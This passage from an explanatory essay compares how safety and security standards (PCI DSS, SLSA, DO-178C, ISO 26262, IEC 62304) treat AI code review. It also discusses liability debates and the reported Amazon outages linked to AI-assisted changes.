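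The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) also makes it harder to remove people altogether. It requires companies to separate the roles of developing software and running it, so that only reviewed and approved changes reach customers. According to the accompanying guidance, two people would then have to collude to hide a fraud. If one engineer controlled both the coding agent and the AI reviewer, that engineer could hide a fraud alone, however good the reviewer was at finding bugs.

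The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance on AI is more explicit. It accepts that AI systems may write, test and deploy software, but advises companies not to automate the whole pipeline and to keep a person responsible for overseeing it. At StrongDM's software factory, people oversee the process but never read the code, so whether it follows this advice depends on what counts as oversight. The council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) also allows AI to help an assessor review documents, but not to be the assessor who decides whether a company complies.

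SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, is stricter about code review. At the highest level of its *Source* requirements, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. Only humans qualify, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count toward the two. The uploader can be one of them, so a change uploaded by an engineer needs one other human reviewer, while a bot that uploads its own change needs two.

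However, an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule. The examples are narrow, such as a bot that moves code between projects, but the text does not limit the exemption to such cases. The exemption does require that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A company where one engineer can rewrite the AI reviewer's instructions would arguably fail that condition.

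DO-178C, a safety standard for aircraft software, requires someone other than the developer to carry out many checks on the most critical code, but it allows a tool to take that person's place. If nobody verifies the tool's output, the company must first qualify the tool by showing that it is dependable for that use. That would be difficult for a language model whose verdicts vary between runs and whose supplier keeps replacing it.

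ISO 26262, for road vehicles, requires independent people to review key safety documents. At the highest risk levels, these reviewers must come from outside the department that wrote the documents. The standard strongly recommends inspecting the code of higher-risk systems, but lets a company use other methods if it can justify them. IEC 62304, for medical device software, requires manufacturers to verify the code and record the results, but has no general rule that someone other than the code's author must review it.

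| Rule | Software covered | Must a person review the code? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Card payments | No, if the company uses automated review |
| SLSA, highest source level | Any, voluntarily | Yes, two people, unless the organisation exempts a bot |
| DO-178C | Aircraft | For many checks on critical code, a second person or a qualified tool |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Required for key safety documents, not for every code change |
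| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Left open |

Most of these rules therefore don't forbid AI code review, but a low miss rate reported by the supplier isn't enough to meet them. A company usually has to show why its method is adequate, which is statistically hardest for the software that could do the most harm.

### Who answers for a change that nobody read

Monperrus acknowledges the objection that automated approval leaves an accountability gap, because laws and company rules are written for decisions made by a named person. He replies that companies already govern automated gates, such as test suites that block releases and security scanners that stop unsafe code, without holding a named person accountable for each result. He thinks AI review can be governed the same way, with people deciding uncertain or risky cases.

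Monperrus also expects AI reviewers to keep better records than human reviewers. An AI reviewer can log which lines it examined and why it approved them, while a human may leave only a brief comment. He predicts that regulators will one day accept certificates of AI review as evidence that a company took due care. He adds that ethical questions, such as whether a feature invades users' privacy, belong in product planning, not in the review of individual changes.

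The comparison with existing gates leaves out how companies have normally used them. A test suite or scanner can block a change, but a person has usually still had to approve any change that passes. When a scanner misses a flaw, managers can ask that person what went wrong. An AI reviewer with the power to approve changes removes that person. Its log may explain the decision, but a harmed customer still needs a person or company that can compensate them. Monperrus himself leaves open who should be liable when an agent approves a harmful change, and he keeps a named person for regulated code.

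Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* takes the opposite view in an analysis of StrongDM, which sells security software that no person has reviewed. If an agent's subtle mistake lets an intruder into a customer's systems, responsibility might lie with the engineers who designed the software factory, the AI model's supplier or StrongDM itself. It argues that product liability, professional licensing and warranties all developed without such software in mind.

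It also identifies a problem with disclosure. StrongDM could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it and that its satisfaction score was above the company's threshold. But the customer would have no accepted standard for deciding whether the score was high enough, and no method for auditing whether the coding and testing agents shared blind spots.

Software companies have long sold products "as is", with contract clauses that limit what they owe if something breaks. The Stanford analysis criticizes the fact that these clauses now cover software that nobody has looked at. It suggests warranties tied to test coverage or satisfaction scores, but notes that companies may not offer them because insurers have no category for pricing the risk and investors could see the warranties as an unnecessary liability.

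Existing law partly settles who is liable for defective software. A customer can usually bring a claim against the company that sold the software, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The law leaves a more serious gap for negligence claims, where a court has to decide what reasonable care would have been. There is little agreement yet on whether approval by an AI reviewer is enough.

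Requiring an engineer's signature helps more if the engineer has time to read the code and something to lose by approving it carelessly. An engineer who signs 50 changes a day without reading them provides a name for the sign-off but catches almost no defects.

For lower-risk code, a company could instead make a named engineer responsible for the review process. For the shop's help pages, that engineer would decide which changes the AI may approve, check a sample of them and answer for failures. This fits Monperrus's view that nobody needs to be responsible for every verdict, and it gives customers and courts someone who can explain why the company trusted the AI reviewer. However, the company's engineers might still lose the ability to understand the code, which is the greatest danger when something fails, according to the Stanford analysis.

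### Incidents and what companies say about them

The best-known reports of failures linked to AI coding tools concern Amazon. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in early 2026 that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two recent outages at AWS, its cloud business. Amazon described the first as a brief interruption in December 2025 to one service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and denied that the second had happened.

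Amazon blamed that interruption on misconfigured access controls and said the same mistake could have happened with any tool or none. Its new safeguards still included mandatory review by a second person before anyone gets access to live systems.

A larger dispute followed in March 2026, after an outage stopped some customers from seeing prices or checking out on Amazon's shopping site. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained on the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon attributed the outage to a release of new code. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*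 (2026).

Rogelberg adds that a senior vice president reportedly wrote of requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any such rule. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far. But the AI tool's advice evidently contributed to the incident, even if better safeguards would have contained the damage.

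None of these reports shows that an AI reviewer approved a faulty change, so they are weak evidence against AI review. In the wiki incident, though, an AI reviewer that consulted the same outdated page might have agreed with the mistaken advice, while a colleague who knew the system might have spotted the error. Human involvement didn't guarantee that the error would be caught either, since an engineer had acted on the advice.

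The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in spring 2026 is better documented, and both human and automated reviewers missed it. The few public cases can't show which kind of review fails more often, because companies rarely publish the causes of their failures and outsiders depend on the companies' accounts.

Clinton writes that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. If both figures cover the same period, downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. This is encouraging for routine changes, but Intercom may have chosen its safest changes for automatic approval, and downtime doesn't measure harm from leaked data or wrong payments.

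Companies that sell AI reviewers still recommend human review for the most sensitive code. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Approvals gives billing code as an example of code that might need two people, and the product is unavailable to customers who use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Clinton reports that entire codebases at Anthropic have strict human approval processes. Tests of essential rules, such as the rule that users must never be able to read each other's data, trigger additional manual reviews.

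OpenAI's researchers likewise warn against treating a clean AI review as a guarantee. Both companies would benefit commercially if customers trusted their AI reviewers more, so their warnings are more credible, although the warnings also protect them from blame when a customer's code fails.
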